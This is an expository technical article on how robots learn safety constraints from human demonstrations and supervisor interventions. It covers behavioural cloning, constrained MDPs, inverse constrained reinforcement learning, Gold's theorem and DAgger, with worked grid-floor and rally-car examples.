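# What an AI learns from human interventions and from human demonstrations

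## Demonstrations, interventions and safety constraints

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines imitation learning as a form of machine learning in which an agent acquires a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to program. An early example is ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to map camera images to driving actions, which Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University described in 1988. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts ALVINN among the field's first successes and reports that it drove a vehicle across North America with a single hidden layer of five units.

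A demonstrator is a person who teaches an AI system in training, the learner, by performing a task for it to copy. A supervisor is a person who watches the learner act and can step in when it goes wrong. Demonstrators and supervisors leave different records, and the difference matters most when they are teaching the learner what it must never do.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

Researchers usually describe acting over time as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in a state, which contains all the information it needs to choose an action. A car's state, for example, might include its position, its speed and the obstacles nearby. The agent then takes an action, chosen from a short list (left, right, brake) or a continuous range, such as steering angles. The action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and produces a reward, which is a positive or negative number.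 The reward function r(s, a) gives the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and it represents what the designer wants. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) illustrates these terms with a rabbit on a floor of four cells. The rabbit moves east and receives 0, moves north onto a carrot and receives 10, then moves west into a hazardous cell and receives −100, for a total of −90. Reinforcement learning methods learn from rewards. They search for the policy with the highest expected total, usually after multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay.

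A demonstration is a trajectory that a human produced by doing the task from start to finish, often by steering the robot with a joystick. It records states and actions but no rewards. Behavioural cloning turns demonstrations into a policy by ordinary supervised learning, the technique also used to train a program to label photographs. Osa and colleagues cite a 1996 work by Bain and Sammut for the name. The programmer splits the demonstrations into M pairs of a state s and the demonstrator's action a, then adjusts the policy's parameters θ to minimise the average mismatch, (1/M) Σ ℓ(a, f(s, θ)). Here f(s, θ) is the policy's output in state s, and ℓ measures its distance from what the demonstrator did. For steering angles, ℓ can be the squared difference. When the policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, training raises the probability it gives to the demonstrator's choice. Santana points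 out that the method assumes the demonstrator acts optimally. It also suffers from covariate shift, in which the learner's own small errors carry it into states that the demonstrations do not cover.

### Safety constraints and low rewards

A safety constraint is a limit that holds however much reward crossing it would bring. A low reward doesn't set such a limit, because the agent adds it to all its other rewards. If eleven carrots lie behind the rabbit's hazardous cell, the carrots give a total reward of 110 and the hazard gives −100, so without discounting the best policy goes through the hazard. Bista (2026) likewise warns in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may still choose a collision with a penalty of −100 if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the designer scaled the penalty badly, or if the agent's estimates are wrong in unfamiliar states.

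A very large penalty can sometimes produce the same behaviour as a prohibition. If every action has a certain outcome and a safe route exists, the penalty only has to exceed the most that the agent could gain by violating the constraint. Designers rarely know that amount. When outcomes are uncertain, the expected penalty is also smaller the less likely a violation is. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a −100 collision lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.1, which a slightly faster route can offset.

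The usual remedy is to measure reward and harm separately. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises expected reward J_R(π) only among policies whose expected cost J_C(π) stays within a limit d. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show with a small example that a fixed penalty cannot always reproduce the effect of such a limit. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level, say 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, exactly at the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x, and no choice of c gives π/6. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is well within the limit but cos x has its worst possible value.

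Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints improve accountability. Anyone can check a stated limit, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning. They do not recommend constraints in every case, because penalties may suit soft preferences better, constrained problems can be hard to solve, and a limit that holds on the training data may fail on new data.

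Even among constraints there are degrees of strictness. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common versions. One of them names a set of unsafe states and caps the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted:

E[ Σ γ^h · 1(s_h is unsafe) ] ≤ ξ

The term 1(·) equals 1 when the state at step h is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If ξ is 0.1 and there is no discounting, an agent could enter an unsafe state once in ten runs and still comply. If ξ is zero and γ is above zero, only policies with no chance of entering an unsafe state comply, which makes this the version closest to an everyday prohibition. Other versions require the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1, and the threshold may vary over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

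### The parts of an intervention

An intervention is any act by which the supervisor interrupts the learner. It is more useful to consider its four parts separately than to treat it as the single event it may appear to be in a log file. The parts are when the supervisor chose to interrupt, the rejection of what the learner was doing, the correction, and the preceding period in which the supervisor did not interrupt.

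The moment a supervisor intervenes is informative because they could have acted earlier or later. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model the supervisor as adding up the learner's recent errors and stepping in once the sum passes a threshold, which is lower for an attentive person than for a distracted one. Timing also limits what a takeover can teach. In their example, a robot veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor waits until just before the crash, the takeover shows the learner how to avoid trees but may not show it how to stay on the path. In an experiment with four scenarios, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who waited until closer to the point of failure.

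A veto signals only that the learner must not continue, without showing what it should do instead. It also doesn't identify the mistake, because the learner may have taken a series of actions before the supervisor reacts, some of them harmless. A slower reaction leaves more actions to consider and makes the mistake harder to find. Zhu and colleagues set out to solve this problem.

The correction consists of the actions that the supervisor takes or supplies in place of the learner's. Some interventions include no correction. For example, a person who presses an emergency stop button vetoes the learner's action but doesn't supply another. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) says that most earlier research treats a correction either as a new demonstration or as evidence that the human prefers the new motion to the old one. Both approaches ignore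 the human's decision to intervene.

To find out what that decision adds, Wang and colleagues analyzed 3,585 corrections from 120 people who watched a robot arm fit blocks into holes and could push it at any time. One model estimated the person's intended target from where they grasped the arm and the direction of their first push. Adding the timing improved its estimates, except when the data included corrections from the last tenth of the movement. A second model used the place where the person let go of the arm. Timing did not improve this model, probably because people usually let go very close to the target. Timing therefore helped to guess the goal early but did not sharpen the estimate of where a block may go. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the simplicity of the task. That is plausible, but the value of timing for learning constraints remains unproven.

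Silence is a period in which the supervisor could have intervened but did not. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, treated it as a source of data in its own right. They assume that the supervisor regards some combinations of state and action as "good enough" and leaves the learner alone while it stays within them, even if the supervisor would have acted differently. "Good enough" is a weaker judgment than approval, and silence conveys it only if the supervisor is paying attention. *MILE* (2025) describes several methods that use silence, through constraints or through weights on the data, and criticizes them all for not modeling why the expert chose not to intervene.

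### One lap, recorded twice

Spencer and colleagues give the example of a rally car driven by a learner while a supervisor watches. When the car starts to skid off the track, the supervisor takes over, recovers it and hands control back. To add some invented numbers, suppose the learner drives well enough for twenty seconds, a little left of the line an expert would choose, then enters a bend too fast and slides towards the outer edge. The supervisor takes the wheel, brakes, steers back to the middle over three seconds and lets go, and the learner finishes the lap. On another day, the supervisor drives the whole lap as a demonstration.

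| Part | Lap with an intervention | Demonstrated lap |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Twenty seconds of the learner's own driving, off the ideal line, which the supervisor tolerated | None: the learner was not driving, so there was nothing to tolerate |
| Moment | Second 20, with the car sliding towards the outer edge | None |
| Veto | The slide must not continue | None: the expert took the bend at a safe speed, so no speed carries a mark as too fast |
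| Correction | Three seconds of braking and steering, from the edge back to the middle | Only if the expert happened to run wide and recover |
| Complete route by a competent driver | Missing: the expert drove for three seconds | The whole lap, from start to finish |

The demonstrator drives near the middle of the track, so the record shows where a good driver goes but not how far from the middle a car can safely stray. The supervised lap gives evidence about that limit, because the supervisor let the car spend twenty seconds off the ideal line but intervened when it slid towards the edge.

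The demonstration shows the whole route to the finish line. A correction ends when the car is safe again, usually well before the finish, and the learner drives the rest of the supervised lap itself. A learner that had no idea how to reach the finish would not have learned it from the supervisor's three-second correction. If a supervisor steps in only to prevent accidents, a car that never leaves the starting line would give them no reason to intervene, and its record would contain no corrections.

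### A floor with forbidden tiles

Driving has too many states for exact counting, so this example uses a floor of 16 tiles, four by four. A robot starts in corner A1 and must reach D1, the corner at the other end of the same edge. It can move only to a tile that shares a side with its own. Each move subtracts one point from its reward, so reward alone favours the straight path along the edge.

| | A | B | C | D |
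|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| **3** | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| **2** | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| **1** | start | ? | ? | goal |

The start and the goal are safe. Each of the 14 other tiles has a probability of 1/4 of being forbidden, independently of the rest. Only the human knows which tiles are forbidden. In Wachi and colleagues' terms, the forbidden tiles are the set of unsafe states and the threshold ξ is zero, so the robot may never step on one, however many moves it would save. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible layouts, and any single layout with few forbidden tiles is more likely than any single layout with many. In some layouts, such as those that forbid both A2 and B1, the robot cannot leave its corner without stepping on a forbidden tile, so a demonstrator has no route to show.

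In a demonstration on this floor, a human steers the robot from A1 to D1. In an intervention, the robot follows its own route, and the supervisor stops it when it is about to enter a forbidden tile. The supervisor may then steer it elsewhere or let it choose where to go next.

What the robot can conclude from demonstrations or interventions depends partly on what it assumes about the human. Behavioural cloning assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Spencer and colleagues' interaction model assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the learner leaves the good-enough region. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) assumes that the expert always knows the best corrective action and performs it accurately, although it acknowledges that real people can be suboptimal or inconsistent. Such assumptions let a learner draw conclusions that the recorded states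 and actions alone would not support, but those conclusions can be false if the supervisor is tired or intervenes late.

For each kind of data, which layouts of the floor does the record rule out? What must the learner assume about the human to choose among the remaining layouts, and how often do real people behave as assumed?

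## What demonstrations reveal about forbidden actions

On its own, a demonstration on the four-by-four floor rules out only the layouts that forbid a tile the human stepped on. A demonstrator who respects the constraints shows the learner only permitted behaviour, so the learner has to infer which of the actions it didn't see are forbidden.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whatever its task. Suppose a person shows this robot how to make toast. They break no plates, leave the freezer shut and put the bread in the left slot of the toaster. Breaking a plate is forbidden, opening the freezer would have been useless, and the right slot would have worked just as well. The demonstration includes none of these three actions, so it doesn't show which one is forbidden.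 Behavioural cloning lowers the probability of whatever the demonstrator did not do, so the robot learns to avoid using the right slot as well as breaking plates.

### Gold's theorem

In a 1967 mathematical study of language learning, E. Mark Gold established a limit on what anyone can learn from positive examples alone. Johnson (2004) explains the setup in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. A language is a set of sentences, and the learner has to work out which language from a given class it is hearing. It receives a text, an endless sequence that contains every sentence of the language at least once and no others. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It identifies the language "in the limit" if all its guesses are correct from some point on. To learn the class, it must succeed on every text for every language in the class.

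By Gold's Theorem I.8, no learner can do this if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. For any given learner, the proof constructs a text on which that learner fails. The text starts with sentences from a small finite language until the learner settles on it, then adds sentences from a larger finite language that contains the first, and so on. If the learner switches to the larger language each time, it keeps changing its answer and never settles on the infinite language that contains them all. If it jumps to the infinite language, the text can stay inside the current finite one, and no later sentence will show the learner that its guess was too large.

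Negative examples remove the difficulty. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives a simple strategy in which the learner keeps guessing the infinite language until a negative example contradicts it, leaving only finite languages. When an AI learns constraints, permitted actions correspond to sentences in the language, and a veto is a negative example.

The theorem applies only to infinite classes of languages, not to a single language. Gold also found an exception for texts generated by a restricted kind of program. The floor has a finite number of possible layouts, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If the robot's owner eventually stepped on every permitted tile, the robot could always guess that only the tiles its owner had stepped on so far were permitted, and it would eventually be right.

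An efficient demonstrator has no reason to visit every permitted tile, so demonstrations lack the complete coverage of Gold's texts, which eventually include every sentence in the language. Johnson points out that a learner who counts a sentence's absence against it still fails in Gold's setting, because the theorem covers every learner. A sentence can appear arbitrarily late in a text. But a person on an errand chooses actions for a purpose, so if she passes up a better option, a learner that knows the purpose can treat that as evidence that the option may be forbidden.

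### The evidence in a detour

Researchers usually assume that the demonstrator seeks a known reward efficiently, within constraints that the learner doesn't know. If the demonstrator gives up reward by taking a detour, this implies that a constraint rules out the more direct route. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a cartoon of two bridges. The demonstrator takes the longer way because a lion occupies the lower bridge. The learner's simulator contains no lion, but the learner can still conclude that there is some reason to avoid the lower bridge.

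*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned the idea into an algorithm. It samples trajectories that would have outperformed the demonstration while obeying the known constraints, such as the physics of the robot. Each of these trajectories must break an unknown constraint, or the demonstrator would have done better. An integer program then looks for an unsafe set that all of these trajectories enter and no demonstration does.

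Suppose the robot's owner crosses the floor in five moves, from A1 up to A2, along B2 and C2 to D2, and down to D1. The only shorter route is the direct one through B1 and C1, which takes three moves, so at least one of those two tiles must be forbidden. To find out which, the robot needs a further assumption about how she chooses between equally short routes. Suppose she picks at random among the shortest allowed ones.

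| Forbidden on the direct route | Prior probability | Shortest allowed routes | Chance of her walk | Prior × chance | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tile | 9/16 | 1, of three moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 only | 3/16 | 2, of five moves | 1/2 | 3/32 | 3/8 |
| C1 only | 3/16 | 2, of five moves | 1/2 | 3/32 | 3/8 |
| Both tiles | 1/16 | 1, of five moves | 1 | 2/32 | 1/4 |

If only B1 were forbidden, she could also have come down early, from C2 to C1, so the walk she took had probability 1/2. If both were forbidden, her walk was the only five-move route. Dividing each product by their sum, 8/32, gives the posterior probabilities in the last column. The probability that B1 is forbidden, alone or with C1, rises from 1/4 to 5/8, as does the probability for C1.

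The four tiles she crossed in row 2 are certainly safe. The eight tiles in rows 3 and 4 stay at 1/4, because she had no reason to go there whether or not they were forbidden. Of the 16,384 layouts, 768 remain.

### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

Real demonstrators are rarely perfectly efficient. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by assuming that better trajectories are exponentially more likely. If C is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of a trajectory ξ that avoids C is

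P(ξ | C) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z(C)

and any trajectory that enters C has probability zero. R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward. The number β describes how closely the demonstrator pursues it, from 0 for random behaviour towards infinity for perfect optimisation. Z(C) is the sum of e^(βR) over all trajectories that C allows, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood is the product of their probabilities:

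P(D | C) = Π e^(βR(ξᵢ)) / Z(C)^N

The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so if no demonstration breaks the constraint, the choice of C affects only Z(C). A smaller Z(C) makes the demonstrations more likely, so the best constraint is the one that removes the most probability from trajectories that nobody demonstrated.

Taken literally, this recipe fails. Scobee and Sastry warn that an unrestricted search will always forbid everything absent from the demonstrations. They instead add one small constraint at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature of the environment:

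1. Calculate how the demonstrator would behave under the constraints found so far, and what share of the trajectories would violate each remaining candidate.
2. Discard any candidate that a demonstration violates.
3. Add the candidate that eliminates the largest share.
4. Stop when a new constraint barely improves the match between predicted and demonstrated trajectories. The measure is the KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another.

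This greedy search may miss the best combination of constraints, but Scobee and Sastry prove a limit on how much worse its choice can be. After two steps, it eliminates at least 75% of the probability that the best pair of constraints would, and this guarantee falls towards 63% as the number of steps grows.

The owner's walk shows what the method does with very little data. If we consider only routes of up to five moves that never revisit a tile, there are seven. With β set to 1, the direct route has a probability of 55% and the six detours have about 7.5% each. Forbidding either B1 or C1 would eliminate 85% of the probability. If the algorithm picks B1, two routes remain, and forbidding C1 as well leaves only the one she took. The method ends with both tiles forbidden, but the calculation in the table gave that conclusion a probability of only 1/4. The two answers differ mainly because Scobee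 and Sastry treat every set of constraints as equally likely beforehand, whereas forbidden tiles are rare on this floor.

The problem gets worse if the model allows routes of up to seven moves. Even with B1 and C1 forbidden, it gives some probability to routes through row 3. Forbidding B3 would eliminate 37% of the remaining probability, well above the stopping threshold that Scobee and Sastry used. The method would therefore mark B3 as forbidden after a single walk, even though an efficient walker had no reason to enter it.

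Their own experiments, which used demonstrations generated on a simulated nine-by-nine grid with several kinds of constraint, show the same weakness. The algorithm inferred fewer false constraints when it had more demonstrations, and more of them when its stopping rule was laxer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very lax rule, its predictions matched the data closely but relied on many false constraints. With 100 demonstrations it found constraints of every kind, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which an agent heading for the goal would hardly ever do anyway.

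Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first estimated the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and marked three that were free. The formula is exact only where the outcome of each action is certain. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the approach to environments with chance outcomes, where the algorithm must also estimate how much risk the demonstrator accepts.

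### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states to test one by one, so Anwar and colleagues replace the list of constraints with a neural network, ζ, which takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the action is permitted in that state. For a whole trajectory τ, ζ(τ) is the product of the values at each step, so one forbidden step brings it close to zero.

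Training alternates between a policy and the network. The algorithm first trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can while staying within what ζ currently permits, and records M trajectories from it. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ in the direction that makes the N expert trajectories more likely:

∇L(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇log ζ(τ, expert) − (1/M) Σ ∇log ζ(τ, policy)

The first sum raises ζ where the expert goes, and the second lowers it where the policy goes. Where the expert and the policy behave alike, the two effects cancel. The network therefore learns to forbid high-reward behaviour that the expert avoids. Retraining under the stricter network pushes the policy towards the next highest-reward route, and the cycle repeats. An additional term pushes ζ towards 1 everywhere, to keep the network from forbidding more than is needed to explain the data.

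In one test, an agent was supposed to drive clockwise round a track and earned 3 points each time it drove onto certain tiles. When trained on reward alone, it stepped back and forth on one of these tiles. Two other tests used simulated walking robots, a two-legged "half cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", which can run backwards more easily than forwards. Anwar and colleagues forbade them to go more than three units backwards. In all three tests, the method performed as well as the expert, but so did a variant of GAIL, a well-known imitation learning algorithm.

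Only a transfer test distinguished the two methods. Anwar and colleagues applied the constraints learned from the ant to a simple point-shaped robot with a different task and to an ant with two disabled legs. With the constraint from their own method, both robots performed at expert level. With the GAIL variant's constraint, they committed no violations but earned less reward than a robot that ignored constraints, apparently because the constraint forbade too much. A low violation count is therefore poor evidence that a learner has found the right constraint, since a robot that never moves also commits no violations.

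### What weakens the inference

Inferring forbidden actions from demonstrations depends on knowing what the demonstrator wanted. If the owner likes the sunlight in row 2, she loses nothing by taking the detour, so it doesn't imply a barrier. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, note that inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes access to the task reward behind the demonstrations. Learning the reward from the same demonstrations is difficult, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which a person stops the robot, and lists the known reward and the optimal demonstrator as two assumptions this method doesn't need.

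Inefficiency has a similar effect. Suppose the owner would take this exact detour one time in ten out of habit even when neither tile is forbidden, and that she behaves as before in the other cases. The probability that neither tile is forbidden then rises from zero to 18%. Chou and colleagues' procedure tolerates an inefficient demonstrator if the inefficiency has a known bound. On the floor, the conclusion still holds if she may waste at most one move, but not if she may waste two. Carelessness can also hide a constraint. Scobee and Sastry's method drops any candidate constraint that even one demonstration violates, so if the owner stepped onto B1 once by mistake, the method would never identify that tile as forbidden.

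A constraint that never gets in the demonstrator's way leaves no trace at all. The mathematics of constrained optimisation makes this precise. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at any well-behaved optimum. Write the constraint at step t as c(s, a) ≤ 0. The conditions assign it a multiplier λ, which measures how strongly the constraint pushes the demonstrator away from what reward alone would favour, and they require

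λ ≥ 0 and λ · c(s, a) = 0

If the demonstrator is strictly inside the limit, c is negative, so λ must be zero and the constraint doesn't affect what she does there. A driver who keeps to 60 km/h because of heavy traffic doesn't reveal whether the limit is 80 or 100.

More demonstrations of the same task do not help with such constraints. After the robot has seen the owner take the same walk five times, the probability that B1 and C1 are both forbidden rises to 84%, because she would probably have used the other route by then if only one were forbidden. The probabilities for rows 3 and 4 stay at 1/4 after any number of walks. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), different sets of constraints may explain the same demonstrations, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for the smallest set that makes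 them most likely. This preference for small sets is a convention for breaking ties, and it leaves the robot free to enter row 3 without any evidence that the row is safe.

### Several tasks and unknown rewards

A second demonstration, on a different errand, can settle whether a place is forbidden, even though it shows only permitted actions. Suppose the owner next walks from D1 to C1 to pick up a cup. C1 must be permitted, so only a prohibition on B1 can explain her earlier detour, and the probability that B1 is forbidden rises from 5/8 to 1.

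Kim and colleagues built this into an algorithm. They describe constraint learning as a game between two players. One trains a policy π for the highest reward that the current constraint allows. The other chooses, from a set of candidates, the constraint c that best separates this policy from the expert's policy π_E, by maximising the difference in their expected costs, J(π, c) − J(π_E, c). With one task, the second player tends to forbid every state that the expert did not visit, particularly if the policy explores widely. The robot would then avoid row 3 on every later errand. With several tasks, each has its own known reward and policy, but all share one constraint, which no expert may violate. Each new task can therefore show that some states the other experts did not visit are allowed.

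They also state when such data would identify the true constraint. If the constraint limits total expected cost, identifying it takes as many different expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, which is 64 for the floor with four directions of movement. Every expert must be giving up reward because of the constraint, and none may be a mixture of the others. Kim and colleagues call this condition strong and exact recovery a "red herring" in realistic problems. For a single task, they prove only that, with enough rounds of the game, the learner earns at least the expert's reward while its excess violation of the true constraint shrinks towards zero. In simulated control tasks, they recovered the true constraint in some cases when the set of candidates was simple. With deep networks, they matched the expert's safety and performance, but had no guarantee of recovering the true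 constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies the same multi-task method to barrier functions, which controllers use to keep a system inside a safe region.

When nobody knows the demonstrators' rewards, a learner can stay within what they showed. Kim and colleagues describe a method of this kind, proposed by Lindner and colleagues in 2023, that treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the learner choose only among mixtures of the demonstrated trajectories. These mixtures are safe in terms of expected cost. If the learner follows one demonstration with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, its expected cost is the weighted average of theirs, which can't exceed a limit that neither demonstration exceeds. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner may do extremely badly on a new task.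 On the floor, it could repeat the owner's walk to D1 but could not reach A4.

*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) also uses no explicit constraint. Its algorithm trains a policy to visit states and take actions about as often as the expert does. Acting acceptably can be easier than identifying the rule. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved that for every countable collection of languages, an algorithm can eventually produce only new, valid sentences of the true language, even when Gold's theorem rules out identifying that language. The result covers sentences rather than actions with rewards, so it suggests but doesn't guarantee that the same holds for robots. Without an explicit constraint, the owner also has no rule to inspect or transfer to another machine.

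Lin and Brown look for shared limits in many people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. Each person has their own goal, but all regard the same states and actions as unsafe. If that shared aversion is strong enough, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will rank them the same way. The model also learns the goals of whoever supplied the most data, as Lin and Brown confirmed when the majority contributed ten times as many comparisons as the others. They therefore learn a set of skills from the comparisons and train a new policy to combine them. This greatly reduced safety costs in simulation, with task performance close to that of methods given the true safety signal. Unlike demonstrations, though, the comparisons can include unsafe trajectories that people rejected.

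Zhang and colleagues use simulated unsafe examples instead of real ones. Anwar and colleagues' method must let a policy break the unknown constraint during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a real machine. An earlier method that learns from stored data avoids this, but some of its data come from policies that may have violated the constraint. Zhang and colleagues first train a model of how the system moves, using only the expert's safe demonstrations. They then use the model to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward, and treat these as probable violations. For the owner's walk, the generated trajectory would be the straight path along the edge. They combine this evidence with the KKT conditions, which indicate where along the demonstration a constraint is preventing a higher reward. In simulated robot control tasks, the method recovered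 constraints more accurately and produced safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from stored data. It still assumes locally optimal demonstrators and, in its main form, a known reward. The model of motion is also least reliable far from the demonstrations, where there is the least evidence about what is forbidden.

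## DAgger: expert labels on the states the learner reaches

The owner's walk across the floor covered six tiles. If the robot clones that walk and makes one wrong move, from B2 up to B3, it reaches a tile for which it has no example. Its next move is a guess, which may take it further from its training data. This is behavioural cloning's covariate shift problem. The best-known remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that collects more advice from the expert after the learner has started to act.

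### How errors accumulate

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured on the states that the demonstrator visits. The task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The chance of at least one mistake in a run is then at most Tε. In the worst case, the policy never finds its way back after a mistake, so a single mistake can cost as much as T. Multiplying the two gives the bound

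J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε

where J is the total expected cost, π is the learner's policy and π_E is the expert's. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, who also found an example in which the cost really does grow with the square of T.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100. This is the most any policy can cost in 100 steps, so the bound rules nothing out. The actual cost can be lower. A policy that errs with probability 0.01 per step and never recovers is off course for an average of 37 of the 100 steps. With ε = 0.001, it would be off course for about 5 steps in a run of 100 but 19 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A photo classifier with a 1% error rate makes only one mistake per 100 photographs on average, because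 mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect the next.

### The algorithm

Ross and colleagues let the learner act, then ask the expert what they would have done in the states it reached:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any initial policy π₁.
2. In round i, let the expert choose the action with probability βᵢ at each step, and let the learner's policy πᵢ choose it otherwise.
3. Run this mixture for T steps, one or more times, and record every state it visits.
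4. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states. This gives a new dataset Dᵢ of pairs (s, π_E(s)).
5. Add Dᵢ to D, and keep all the earlier data.
6. Train the next policy, πᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that performs best on validation data.

The learner's actions influence which states enter the dataset, but the action recorded for each state is always the expert's.

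The mixing parameter β is unrelated to the β of the previous section. Setting β₁ = 1 gives the expert control for the whole first round, so that round is plain behavioural cloning. Ross and colleagues write the mixture as βᵢπ_E + (1 − βᵢ)πᵢ, but Santana points out that this means switching randomly between the two policies, not averaging their actions. If the expert would pass a tree on the left and the learner on the right, averaging their actions would steer into the tree.

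The simplest version sets β to zero after the first round. Another shrinks it gradually, for example as βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹ with p below 1. The gradual version is useful because a poor early policy tends to visit states that a better one would never reach, and the expert's occasional help keeps those states from filling the dataset. The theory requires only that the average of the βᵢ approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

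### The reduction to online learning

The proof treats DAgger as a case of online learning, in which a learner repeatedly commits to a choice and only then finds out its loss. In round i the choice is the policy πᵢ. The loss ℓᵢ(π) is the average disagreement between a policy π and the expert on the states visited in that round. An online method has "no regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight:

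(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min_π (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) ≤ γ_N, where γ_N shrinks to zero

Choosing the policy that best fits all the data so far, as in step 6, is called Follow-the-Leader. It is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl.

Let ε now be the loss of the best single policy on the pooled data. If β is zero after the first round, the policies' average loss on the states they reached is at most about ε + γ_N. At least one policy must do as well as this average, so if some policy fits the pooled data well, the procedure finds one that rarely disagrees with the expert on the states it reaches.

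The rest of the proof converts disagreements into cost. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, in any state the learner reaches. Now compare a run driven entirely by the expert with one in which the learner drives the first step, then one in which it drives the first two, and so on up to T. Each extra step adds at most u if the learner and the expert disagree, and nothing if they agree. Summing over all the steps gives

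J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε

The full theorem adds a constant and calls for roughly uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra term uTε equals u. If no mistake adds more than three bad steps, the bound is 3, compared with 100 for cloning. If a mistake is irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as high as 100, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. Many safety constraints exist to prevent such mistakes, so the guarantee is weakest where a violation would do the most harm.

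The comparison also assumes that ε is the same for cloning and DAgger. Cloning's ε is the error on the expert's states, while DAgger's also covers states that follow the learner's own mistakes, where the right action may be harder to learn. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise cautions that the improved bounds depend on the no-regret assumption and on low loss in the visited states. Deep neural networks do not have convex losses, so the proof does not strictly cover most modern uses of DAgger.

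### What the experiments found

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with simple linear models on two video games and a handwriting task. In *Super Tux Kart*, a person supplied the correct steering for a kart on a track floating in space, where any large error made the kart fall. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all similar and seldom showed how to recover. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and did not fall at all after 15.

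In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples, DAgger covered an average of 2,980 units when β dropped to zero after the first round, and 3,030 when β halved each round. DAgger learned more slowly when β fell by only a tenth each round. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never showed how to get free.

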